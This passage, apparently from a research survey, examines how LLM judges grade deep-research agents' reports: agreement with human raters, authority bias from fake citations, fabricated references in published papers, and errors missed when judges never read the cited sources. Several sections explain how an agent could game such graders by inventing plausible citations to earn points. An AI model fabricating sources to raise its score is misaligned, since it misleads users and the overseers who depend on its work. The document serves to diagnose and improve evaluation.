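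A full rubric has about 26 criteria, so one penalty matters less. If the positive weights totaled 75, avoiding a penalty of 4 would raise the score by about 5 percentage points. That is more than the 1.3-point gap between the average scores of the two best agents, Google's and OpenAI's, but the averages would change less because only some tasks have a criterion like this.

### What agreement with people shows

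Researchers usually validate a grader by comparing its verdicts with people's. The four benchmarks did this in different ways.

| Grader | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, RACE | Three specialists per task scored reports from four agents on 50 Chinese tasks | RACE agreed with them on 71.3% of pairs of reports; they agreed with one another on 68.4% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Nine annotators marked the criteria for 303 reports | F1 of 0.72 to 0.76 for pass-or-fail verdicts, and 0.53 to 0.57 with partial verdicts |
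| *DRACO* | An internal study compared people with possible judges | No agreement figure given |
| *DEER*, 101 items | Two experts rated each of 45 reports | Judges agreed with them on 84% of pairs on average; they agreed with one another on 79% |
| *DEER*, claim checker | Two people compared 100 claims with their cited sources | F1 of up to 0.92 |

F1 combines two rates: how often the judge is right when it gives a verdict, and what share of the cases that deserve that verdict it finds. A perfect judge scores 1.

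Only the last row directly tests whether the grader can recognize a supported claim. The result is encouraging, but 100 claims is a small sample, and F1 doesn't show how many bad citations the judge accepted. The program also has to sort the claims correctly before checking them, and its F1 for sorting was at most 0.69. If it wrongly classes a claim as needing no source, it never checks that claim.

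In the other rows, high agreement doesn't show that anyone verified the claims, because two readers who never open a link can both accept a plausible but invented study. The specialists in the RACE study rated the same four dimensions as the judge, plus overall quality, so a false citation could lower their scores only if they noticed it. Sharma and colleagues don't report asking their annotators to open the sources.

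Poor judgments about sources can also have little effect on a judge's overall agreement with people, because only 3.5% of Sharma and colleagues' criteria concern references. A judge that got all of those wrong and everything else right would still match people on 96.5% of the criteria. After adjusting for the number of criteria in each category, the judge and the annotators disagreed most often about references in five of six comparisons. The pass-or-fail version agrees better with people overall, but it is also the version that doesn't penalize partly uncited statements.

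High correlations can be equally uninformative. RACE's average scores for the four agents correlated at 0.995 with the specialists' averages. But when Du and colleagues prompted the judge for a score without RACE's criteria or reference report, the correlation was still 0.989. With only four agents, a crude grader can put the averages in the right order while misjudging many individual reports. Scores from the plain prompt matched the specialists' judgments on only 58.9% of pairs.

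Judges can also agree on which systems are best without checking any sources. *DRACO* used three judges to score the same reports. Perplexity's best system got 70.5% from Gemini 3 Pro, 50.4% from GPT-5.2 and 75.5% from Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three judges ranked the same four systems highest, with Perplexity's first, but none of them had a step for reading the sources.

### A closer look at validation

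In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) tested how much human preferences reveal about a grader's individual scores. They studied ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of computer science questions that some of them had helped to build. Its overall score averages four measures: coverage of the expected points, relevance, citation precision and citation recall.

Five experts ranked reports from six systems by overall preference, and Hwang and colleagues turned the rankings into pairs, counting ties. The experts agreed with one another on 55.0% of pairs, and the grader's overall score agreed with them on 51.6%, which suggests that it predicts a person's preference nearly as well as another person does. Citation precision alone agreed with the experts on only 42.3% of pairs, and citation recall on 41.9%.

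Low figures like these don't show whether the citation scores are correct, and neither would high ones, because a reader may prefer a report for reasons unrelated to its citations. Hwang and colleagues conclude that overall preferences are suitable for ranking systems, but that validating a particular measure requires people to judge that measure directly.

They did this for citations in a follow-up study. Fifteen researchers assessed 80 claims that the judge had also assessed, using the same excerpts from the cited sources. The researchers agreed with the judge in 69% of cases on whether the sources fully supported a claim, and in 75% on whether one particular citation supported it. In 85% of the disagreements about full support, the judge had rated the claim as fully supported and the researcher had not.

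This works out to about 21 claims that only the judge passed and about four that only the researchers passed, so the judge's estimate of the share of fully supported claims would be about 22 percentage points higher than the researchers'. Part of the disagreement came from claims by one system, Elicit, that the researchers found confusing. Without those claims, agreement rose to 75% and 81%.

Another problem is that the systems being graded supplied the excerpts. If a system left out an important qualification or invented a quotation, both the judge and the researchers could accept it. The judge can also award half credit for a source's title alone, so an invented title that fits the claim could earn points even in a measure of support.

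Agreement rates also depend on which systems the researchers compare. Hwang and colleagues found that the grader agreed with experts on 83.7% of pairs when one system was strong and the other weak, but on only 43.4% when the two were similar. RACE's 71.3% and *DEER*'s 84% may therefore reflect how different the reports were as well as how good the judges were.

### Do separate scores and penalties solve the problem?

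A defender of these benchmarks could reply that they already deal with unsupported claims. FACT scores support separately from quality, and other rubrics use negative weights. The results in Du and colleagues' paper do show that a separate score is useful:

| System | RACE score | Citation accuracy | Supported citations per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 48.9 | 81.4% | 111.2 |
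| OpenAI Deep Research | 47.0 | 78.0% | 40.8 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.3 | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 40.2 | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 40.2 | 39.4% | 8.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 28.5 | 94.0% | 9.8 |

A good RACE score doesn't remove the need to check a report's sources. Grok Deeper Search and Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro had almost identical RACE scores, but Grok's citation accuracy was more than twice as high. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest RACE score of the 16 systems in the paper and the highest citation accuracy. Across all 16, the correlation between RACE score and citation accuracy is about −0.26, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few systems.

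The separate score helps only if people use it, because a developer who chooses an agent by its RACE score alone would have no reason to prefer Grok's product to Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro. FACT's count of supported citations can also make a report with many unsupported ones look good. Gemini's agent had by far the highest count, but at 81.4% accuracy, its average report would also contain about 25 unsupported citations, compared with about three for Perplexity Deep Research.

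Averaging the scores avoids having to choose between them but can hide a serious weakness. In *DEER*'s results, GPT-5 without web search scored 2.1 out of 10 on information integrity, which covers the support and quality of its sources, while Claude Opus 4.5's research mode scored 6.0. Their overall scores were nearly the same, at 5.9 and 6.0, because GPT-5 did better on reasoning, structure and style. A minimum score for support would separate the two systems more clearly.

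Negative weights can increase the reward for inventing a citation when the judge doesn't open the sources. In the social media example, an invented citation gains 4 points by avoiding the 4-point penalty for uncited statements. It would gain 8 if the penalty were 8, and nothing if there were no penalty. A larger penalty gives an honest agent more reason to find evidence, but it also strengthens the incentive to fabricate, which matters most if developers use the score as a training reward.

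A penalty for unsupported statements would work better, but only if the judge reads the cited pages. The report with invented studies would then stay at 4 out of 8, the same as if it had cited nothing, so a rubric would need a further deduction to score fabrication lower. *DRACO* has penalties of up to 150 points for citation problems and gives unsupported claims as an example of what a negative criterion can cover.

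Cost is not a strong reason for graders to skip reading the cited sources. *DEER*'s full evaluation costs about $0.50 to $1.00 per report. Once the program has extracted the claims, its most accurate setting checks 1,000 of them against their sources for $3.46.

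## Does a citation raise the score when nobody opens the source?

A judge that never opens the cited pages can still be influenced by the citations. Sharma and colleagues' scoring formula implies that an invented study can earn as much as a real one, but they did not test this. Other researchers have run related tests on shorter answers, keeping the content fixed and changing only the references or other signs of authority. If the verdicts shift consistently, the judge is responding to those signs. Researchers call it authority bias when a judge gives a statement more credit because of who seems to support it, regardless of the evidence.

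### Fake references in short answers

*Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), by Guiming Chen and colleagues, reports an early experiment on this question. Ye, Wang and colleagues cite it in *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) as showing that fabricated citations can disrupt a judge's accuracy. They built CALM, a framework that measures authority bias and 11 other biases.

To test for authority bias, Ye and colleagues used 150 pairs of answers. They had a language model invent a source for one answer in each pair, such as a book with an author, year and page number, and checked whether the judge still chose the same answer. They also repeated the comparison with the original answers, because judges sometimes change their verdicts for no reason.

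| Judge | Same verdict after a fake citation | Same verdict on a plain repeat | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 66.2% | 90.6% | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 78.7% | 92.5% | 13.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 77.9% | 90.4% | 12.5 |
| GLM-4 | 79.6% | 88.4% | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 86.5% | 91.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84.6% | 85.6% | 1.0 |

The gaps are approximate because the repeat rates come from a larger set of 439 pairs. They also don't show whether verdicts moved toward or away from the answer with the fake citation. But in the paper's case studies, judges explicitly gave the citations as a reason for preferring an answer.

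For every judge, fake web addresses changed fewer verdicts than fake books or quotations did. Research agents mostly cite web pages, so fake citations may affect verdicts on their reports less than invented books would.

### What later judges do

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test on 380 pairs of answers in which people had preferred one answer. They had a language model add citations or appeals to authority to the worse answer and remove them from the better one, then counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong. They repeated the test with attractive formatting on other pairs.

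| Judge | Verdicts flipped by citations | Verdicts flipped by formatting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28.2% | 41.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.9% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.9% | 22.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.6% | 17.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 5.8% | 12.2% |
| o4-mini | 5.6% | 13.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.1% | 22.1% |

The citations had little effect on the stronger models' verdicts. Claude's 3.1% amounts to about ten verdicts, and some of those may be due to chance, because the test had no unchanged rerun for comparison. Across all 12 biases in the study, 384 of Claude's verdicts changed from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right.

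The test may also understate the bias. Zhou and colleagues started with 500 pairs and kept only those in which another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still preferred the better answer after the edit. This removed pairs in which the edit had damaged the better answer, but probably also some in which the fake citations were most persuasive. All the judges in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

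### Labels that judges don't mention

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of everyday questions and answers from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories. They kept the answers and stories the same but added a sentence to the prompt about who wrote each one or when.

The main measure is the verdict shift rate, the change in how often the judge picks the first answer when the labels are swapped. On ELI5, GPT-4o picked the first answer 72% of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the second to 1950. With the dates swapped, it picked the first answer 42% of the time, a shift of 30 points.

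| Favored label and alternative | GPT-4o, answers | Gemini, answers | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 over 1950 | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Expert over unknown source | 18 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Human over unknown source | 7 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Human over language model | 4 | 6 | 16 | 22 |

With 100 pairs, a shift of three or four points could easily be chance, but the larger shifts are less likely to be. Preferring recent answers could be reasonable when facts change, which might explain why the date mattered more for factual answers than for stories. Still, the judge had both answers and could have checked them for outdated content.

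The judges also had to explain each verdict. Their explanations referred to qualities such as clarity and completeness and never mentioned the labels. The judges in Ye and colleagues' study did mention fake citations, perhaps because a citation is part of the answer and can look like a strength. A developer who checks for authority bias by reading a judge's explanations could therefore miss some of it.

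### Damaged reference lists in scientific answers

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to research reports in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*. They had four open models judge 169 pairs of cited answers to scientific questions. They prompted the judges to consider "appropriate use of citations" but gave them no sources. In each pair, they altered one answer's reference list and left its text and citation numbers unchanged.

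Scrambling the words in the titles or changing the publication years made the judges choose that answer less often, by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points. When the researchers instead swapped the web addresses, so that the list still looked normal but each title linked to the wrong paper, the drop was only 2.0 to 4.0 points and was statistically significant for just two of the judges.

The judges clearly read the reference lists, but the results for changed years also suggest that they responded more to how a list looked than to whether it could be right. For all four judges, false past years lowered an answer's chances more than false future years did, even though a paper can't have been published in the future. One possible reason is that false past years made the references look old, which would fit the preference for recent answers in Marioriyad and colleagues' results.

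Hou and colleagues also studied unaltered answers, including 12,249 pairs from *SciArena* (2025), a platform where researchers choose between two AI answers to a scientific question. All four judges favored answers whose citations were spread over more sources, and the effect was about three to four times as large as for people. But none of the judges significantly favored answers with more citations in total, and one, a model trained to act as a judge, strongly disfavored them. These are correlations, so other differences between the answers may explain them.

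In some of the 169 pairs, an answer had a citation number with no entry in the reference list, or an entry that the text never cited. People were less likely to choose answers with more of these mismatches, but the mismatches had no significant effect on the judges' choices. Readers can find them without opening a source, and a simple program could count them.

### The missing experiment on full reports

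We found no experiment that adds, removes or fabricates citations in a research agent's full report and measures how the score changes. *Time to REFLECT* comes close, because it plants faults in such reports, including swapped citation markers, but its main results combine the swapped markers with other faults. The size of the effect on long reports is therefore unknown. A citation might matter less among a hundred others, or a long reference list might raise the score more than a single cited book does.

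*RubricAtlas* (2026), which builds rubrics from expert reports, tested whether padding raises scores by adding 40% more text on unrelated subjects to 30 reports by research agents and grading them again. Two judges gave no detectable extra credit for the padding, although a sample of 30 can rule out only effects above about three points. When the researchers instead deleted the passages that answered one question, the score for that question fell by about two thirds. The same design could test the effect of citations by adding invented references instead of padding.

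A citation can also lower a score. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes a pilot with 26 pairs of research ideas, in which a judge that read only the text treated a citation as a sign that the idea was unoriginal. An author could therefore have scored higher by not citing earlier work.

### Do people reward citations they haven't checked?

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized experiment with 303 people. Each participant asked a chatbot ten questions and rated how much they trusted each answer. Depending on their group, they saw zero, one or five citations, which were either relevant search results or links taken at random from other participants' questions.

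Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the links were random. They trusted answers with relevant links more than those with random ones, but five citations earned no more trust than one. Participants checked the citations for only 9.8% of the answers that had any, and "checking" meant hovering over the citation number to see the web address, not reading the page. They tended to place less trust in the answers they checked.

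A much larger dataset comes from Search Arena, a public website where users vote between answers from two anonymous AI systems that search the web. In the paper *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analyzed about 12,000 votes with a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates the odds that one answer beats another. A positive coefficient for a feature means that users tended to prefer answers with more of it.

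The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, which means that an increase of one unit on the study's normalized scale would raise an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to about 55%. For roughly 800 conversations, a language model also compared each claim with its cited page. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported their claims and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so users seem to have rewarded both about equally. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect.

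These results are correlational too, and citations may come with other things users like. For example, longer answers also won more often. Even so, developers train judges and reward models on votes like these, so a preference for unchecked citations can become part of an automated grader.

Researchers voting on *SciArena* were more discerning. The number of citations had a coefficient of only 0.039, compared with 0.155 for supporting citations and −0.154 for irrelevant or contradicting ones. These voters had published papers and had trained for the task, so they may have been better at spotting a source that didn't fit.

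*OmniScientist* (2025), which describes a platform for human and AI scientists, found that evaluators of literature reviews consistently preferred those with more citations. It attributes this to evaluators taking frequent references as a sign of expertise.

### Invented references in published papers

Moderators and journal reviewers also have to decide whether to look up a reference or trust it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers to estimate how many of the cited works don't exist. They searched for each title in two large catalogues of papers, then in Google Scholar if neither had it.

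Some references failed such searches before language models existed, because of formatting errors or obscure sources. The researchers used that failure rate as a baseline and counted only the excess as fabricated. In August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, a server for biology preprints, and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in law and the social sciences. It was 0.39% on the preprint server arXiv and 0.27% in PubMed Central, an archive of journal papers. If those trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections would contain 146,932 fabricated references from 2025.

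Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the nonexistent references submitted to arXiv passed its moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. They also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with their published journal versions and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained.

Real scientists named in fabricated references had published 68.8% more papers on average than scientists named in comparable real references. A fabricated reference might therefore look more convincing than a real one to a judge that can't look up the work.

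The total number of fabricated references is uncertain. *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (Retraction Watch, 2026) describes another audit, published in The Lancet, which also found a steep rise in papers with fabricated references, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that this audit found only 4,046 fabricated references altogether, while Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone. The Lancet audit verified only references with a standard identifier, which may explain part of the gap.

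Faulty software can also make real references look invented. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) withdrew its own estimate that 17% of references in a set of AI survey papers couldn't be traced, after finding that errors in reading PDF files could make references appear untraceable. Zhao and colleagues' baseline removes such errors only if they occur at a constant rate over time.

### When is a citation fair evidence?

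The same audit can be used to defend judges that give credit for citations. Even on SSRN, about 98% of references probably point to real works. If most citations are sound and careful writers cite more than careless ones, a citation is evidence that a claim is sound. It also gives the reader a way to check the claim.

On this view, a judge that can't open sources is right to prefer a cited answer when two answers are otherwise equal. This may justify some of the changed verdicts in CALM, because many of its pairs were close in quality. The changed verdicts in Zhou and colleagues' test are harder to justify, because citations led judges away from answers they had already recognized as better.

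The defense is also weaker for research agents than for scientific papers. Onweller and colleagues' results show that a citation in an agent's report is good evidence that the cited page exists but much weaker evidence that the page supports the claim. When a grader could easily fetch the page and compare it with the claim, doing so is a better test than giving credit for the citation alone.

Citations can also stop being evidence that claims were checked once they earn points. Suppose an agent has checked half the claims in its report, and cites sources for 90% of the checked claims and 30% of the unchecked ones. Then 75% of its cited claims have been checked, so a cited claim is more likely than average to have been checked. If the agent finds that citations raise its score and starts citing sources for 90% of the unchecked claims too, only half of its cited claims have been checked. That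 is the same share as in the whole report, so citations no longer help a judge tell which claims were checked.

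## How many errors does a judge miss when it reads only the report?

A judge that gave no credit for citations would still miss many errors if it read only the report. In the most direct test, judges passed roughly two in five unsupported claims when they saw the claim without its source, and a little over a quarter when they also saw the source. These rates vary widely with the judge, the subject and the way researchers count errors, and some judges catch most errors only because they also reject many sound claims.

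### Why a fluent error is invisible

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example from RAGTruth, a collection of AI answers in which people marked the errors. A user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and answered that they didn't contain enough information to determine the cost, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that read only the answer found nothing wrong in any of three attempts. When it also received the passages, it flagged the answer and pointed to the price range.

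The judge had no reason to suspect the answer, because a careful system writes the same thing when the information really is missing. Other claims raise the same problem. Suppose a report says that free buses cut car traffic in Norhaven by 12%. The council's page might give 12% or 2%, but the report reads the same either way, so a judge that reads only the report can't tell whether the figure is right.

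Reading the report more carefully doesn't help a judge find more errors. When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge a program that looked for contradictions within each answer, the share of marked errors the judge found fell from 65% to 30%. The answers contradicted their sources but not themselves. The program also cut the judge's false alarms from 12.4 to 4.3 per error-free answer.

A judge that reads only the report must rely on what it learned in training to catch errors that the text doesn't reveal. More capable models usually know more, so they should catch more of these errors, but only on subjects they know about. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) lists recent events, rare entities and specialized fields as likely gaps in a model's knowledge, and people often need a research agent for those subjects.

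*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested judges on claims about invented people, so the judges could not rely on what they already knew. They accepted at most 1% of the claims when they saw them alone. When they also saw invented news reports making the claims, they accepted false and true claims at nearly the same rates.

It can be equally hard to tell from a text whether anyone did the work behind it. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* found in a blind test with 26 pairs of research ideas that a judge reading only the text often couldn't tell an idea that researchers had carried out from an untested one.

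### The same judges with and without the source

Kumar and colleagues measured the effect of the source by giving each judge the same instructions with and without it. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. One test used 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims that people have labeled as supported or unsupported by a document. Another used 300 answers from RAGTruth.

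The reported metric for LLM-AggreFact is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims that the judge flags and the share of supported claims that it leaves alone. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Measure | Without the source | With the source |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact | 0.565 to 0.587 | 0.775 to 0.795 |
| F1 for finding errors in RAGTruth | 0.185 to 0.217 | 0.336 to 0.476 |
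| Share of text flagged in error-free RAGTruth answers | 73 to 80% | 25 to 57% |

Without the source document, the judges did only slightly better than guessing on LLM-AggreFact. With it, their false rejection rate fell from 43% to 15%. These rates and the balanced accuracies imply that the false acceptance rate fell less, from about 40–44% to 26–30%.

These claims are short, and each comes with the document that people used to label it. A research report has hundreds of claims and may cite the wrong page, so the rates may not apply to it. Seeing the source also helped judges much less with long documents, raising balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700 on one set of summaries. It may therefore be of little help in grading research reports, since agents often cite long pages.

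The number of missed errors also depends on how researchers match a judge's complaints to the errors people marked. In a larger RAGTruth sample with 562 marked errors, Kumar and colleagues had a small language model decide whether each complaint identified a marked error. By that method, the judge missed 35% of the errors without the source and 9% with it. A second method counted an error as found if the judge quoted text that overlapped it. By this method, the judge missed 5% without the source and 8% with it, because it quoted so much of each answer that it covered most errors by chance. No person checked the matches, although a second model agreed with more than 90% of them. The results in the table don't depend on this matching.

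The authors work at a company called Hosho, and they recorded their predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm when they made them. They tested 81 parts of those predictions. Only 32 met the numerical threshold set in advance, though 50 went in the predicted direction. Most of the numerical predictions drawn from their theory failed. The gap between judging with and without the source was among the results that held up.

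### Does a stronger judge miss less?

The three judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, but their balanced accuracies without the source were within 0.022 of one another. On RAGTruth, the most capable judge scored lower without the source (0.217) than a cheaper judge did with it (0.336). All three were fairly capable commercial models, so the comparison can't show how judges across a wider range of capability would perform.

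Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, compared Claude Opus 5.5 with two much smaller open models as judges. They asked six systems 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as the median efficiency of a type of cell, and calculated the correct answers from a database of 45,441 devices. The systems answered every question in a few sentences, and 20.4% of their answers were correct. Each judge graded these answers under three conditions: seeing only the system's answer, seeing it with up to eight passages the system had retrieved, and seeing it with the correct answer.

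| Judge | What it saw besides the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Nothing | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved passages | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Correct answer | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | Nothing | 45.7% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved passages | 30.1% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | Correct answer | 10.3% | 16.6% |
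| Qwen3-8B | Nothing | 58.0% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieved passages | 25.6% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Correct answer | 17.0% | 7.3% |

A judge's capability clearly matters when it sees only the answer. Opus accepted far fewer wrong answers than either small model. The two small models judged only half of the answers correctly, while a judge that rejected everything would have been right about 79.6% of them. Both small models also gave the top rank to the system that did no searching, although only 4.2% of its answers were correct.

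But Opus's 11.1% depends heavily on which system it was grading. It accepted 6 to 11% of the wrong answers from systems that searched text or used no sources, and 46.6% of those from a system that queried the database directly. That system was also the most accurate of the six, with 52.6% of its answers correct. Its mistakes included calculating a mean instead of a median, which gives an equally plausible number. If better systems generally make errors that are harder to spot, report-only grading will become less reliable as research agents improve.

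The passages hardly helped Opus, because eight excerpts can't confirm a median drawn from hundreds of papers. A grader of research reports will have the same problem whenever an agent calculates a figure from many sources, since no single cited page contains it. Even when a question concerned only one paper, Opus accepted 30.0% of wrong answers with the passages and 35.0% without them. A paper on solar cells, for example, may report several efficiencies, and a system can easily pick the figure for a comparison cell instead of the best one.

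### What happens when the judge gets something other than the source?

Developers often already have a good answer and may give the judge that reference instead of the source. Kumar and colleagues tested this on news summaries in which people had labeled each sentence as correct or wrong. For the reference, they used a human-written summary of the same article.

| What the judge saw besides the summary | Wrong sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged |
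|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% |
| The article | 84% | 31% |
| The reference summary | About 95% | 85% |
| Both | 93% | 70% |

The reference summary did not help the judge on its own, and adding it to the article undid most of the article's benefit. Two good summaries can select different facts, so the judge flagged correct sentences that the reference left out. On questions with a single correct answer, the reference was more useful than the source, in line with what Han and colleagues found. Research reports are more like the news summaries, because two good reports on one subject can differ greatly. This is a reason to be cautious about RACE, whose judge reads a reference report, although RACE scores quality and doesn't ask the judge to find errors.

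*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and found that judges often relied on their own knowledge, despite instructions to grade against the reference. A judge could also wrongly trust its own knowledge over a cited page that reports something surprising.

When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge passages from an unrelated question, false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. With the right passages, they fell to 7.5. In practice, a grader might fetch a login page or a rewritten version of the page the agent read, and then count the mismatch as the agent's error.

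The judge can find almost as many errors without reading the whole source, which matters for cost. When given only the three source sentences closest to each claim, or 11% of the text, it found 98% as many of the marked errors as it did with the full source. But false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, so the test did not meet the standard the researchers had set. The test used 166 answers from RAGTruth, whose passages are much shorter than many documents that research agents cite.

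The judge also doesn't always have to be a large language model. Kumar and colleagues combined many verdicts from a small entailment model, which tests whether one text implies another, as ALCE does. On 390 RAGTruth answers, this method found 92.7% of the marked errors with 5.6 false alarms per error-free answer, while the language model found 91.5% with 7.5 false alarms. The method failed when the text paraphrased its source. On one set of summaries, it flagged 96% of those with invented content but also 92% of the correct ones. Research agents paraphrase constantly, so it would probably flag too many sound claims in their reports.

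### Do judges catch the errors they can see?

Some errors are visible in the report itself, and a report-only judge should be able to catch them. *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with RACE, using a sound report and a fluent but flawed version for each of ten complex questions. The flaws were in the reasoning, such as circular arguments and unsupported claims. RACE's scores for the flawed versions were only about 9% lower on average, and several flawed reports scored higher than the sound ones.

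They also tested out-of-date information, using 20 questions on changing subjects such as the legal status of TikTok in the United States. Reports limited to what was known in January 2025 got almost the same RACE score for comprehensiveness as reports written with information from December 2025 (50.04 and 50.02). One RACE criterion, for example, was whether a report gave the deadline for selling TikTok, and a report could meet it with an old deadline that was no longer correct. The samples are small, and the researchers, most of whom work at Amazon Web Services, were comparing RACE with their own grader.

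*Time to REFLECT* has a larger test, with 472 pairs. Each pair is an original trajectory or report and a copy in which a language model planted one error and left the rest unchanged. Two people checked that every copy contained the intended error and that the original didn't have it in the same place. Fourteen judges then scored the two versions separately. The table shows how often six of them gave the original a higher score.

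| Judge | Reasoning in trajectories (140 pairs) | Tool use in trajectories (132 pairs) | Reports (200 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0% | 2.3% | 9.5% |

The best results were 45.7% for reasoning, 54.5% for tool use and 47.5% for reports. These figures measure how often a judge scored the original strictly higher than the version with a planted error. A tie counted as a failure, so a result below 50%, the rate for picking a version at random, doesn't mean that a judge favored the flawed versions. Ties were likely because the judges gave whole-number scores on short scales, such as 1 to 5, and many of the edits changed only a few words. Llama's 0.0% on reasoning almost certainly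 means that it gave nearly every pair the same score.

The judges probably graded the reports without seeing the sources. The paper includes no prompt for grading reports and doesn't describe giving judges the cited pages. For trajectories, by contrast, the published prompts give the judge the user's query and the agent's full record, which the paper defines as including what each tool returned.

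If the judges didn't have those pages, they couldn't have confirmed some of the planted errors. In one report on investment models, the edit swapped citation numbers 6 and 7, so two claims pointed to each other's sources. In another report, the edit changed "selenate" to "selenite", a different selenium compound. A chemist might notice the second error, but nobody could reliably detect the first without at least the titles of the sources.

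Missing sources can't explain all the failures, however. The best judge registered 50.0% of the edits that only made the writing worse, such as changing "a system admits" to "a system admit". On trajectories where the agent had invented a fact or credited it to the wrong retrieved source, the best score was 51.9%, even though the judge had the record of what the agent retrieved. A grader that supplies the evidence still has to make sure the judge finds the relevant part.

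### Whole reports and small pieces

An error is easier to find in a paragraph than in a long report. *Time to REFLECT* had four judges score either whole reports or short pieces of them, with and without a rubric:

| Judge | Whole report, no rubric | Whole report, rubric | Pieces, no rubric | Pieces, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.0% | 38.0% | 34.8% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.5% | 32.5% | 23.2% | 56.9% |
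| Qwen3-32B | 14.5% | 39.5% | 37.6% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5% | 14.5% | 25.4% | 34.0% |

All four judges did better when they read the report in pieces. With a rubric, GPT-5.4 improved from 38.0% to 55.3%, but without one it gained less than three percentage points. Reading trajectories in pieces also helped, and GPT-5.4 improved from 37.1% to 55.7% with a rubric.

Some of this gain may come from the design of the test, because judging a single piece draws attention to the error in it. In normal use the location of the errors is unknown, so a grader would have to score every piece, which would take more work and create more chances to flag a sound passage. Some faults are also easier to detect in the whole report. For example, the judges were better at noticing that a report had drifted off the subject when they read all of it.

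The rubric raised every judge's results on reports, by as much as 33.7 points for Gemini on pieces. Part of this gain may come from fewer ties, since an average of several scores can take more values than a single whole number. The rubric also raised GPT-5.4's results on whole trajectories by 14 points, but it lowered all four judges' results on individual steps, by between 0.3 points for Gemini and 12.9 for Qwen3-32B. The paper suggests that weaker judges struggle to score several qualities at once while following a long record. A rubric that helps with reports therefore needs separate testing before use on trajectories.

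### Choosing a draft and giving feedback

Missed errors matter more when a grader has to pick the best of several drafts. Another test in *Time to REFLECT* counted a judge as successful only if it scored the original above all four to seven flawed versions. Accuracy was lower than on single pairs, and it fell more for trajectories than for reports. Some drop is inevitable. A judge with an independent 50% chance of scoring the original above each of four flawed versions would score it above all four only about 6% of the time. A developer who generates many drafts and keeps the highest-scoring one can't assume that the judge's accuracy on pairs will hold.

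A judge's feedback can also make an answer worse if a model revises its work in response. Kumar and colleagues tested this on short factual questions, where the judge saw the question and the answer and, in one condition, the source material. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, one round of feedback lowered the share of correct answers by 7.3 percentage points without the source and raised it by 15.7 points with it. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share fell by 3.7 points without the source and rose by 1.3 points with it, while telling the model to revise without any feedback lowered it by 3.0 points, about as much as Gemini's feedback without the source. In both cases, the model sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

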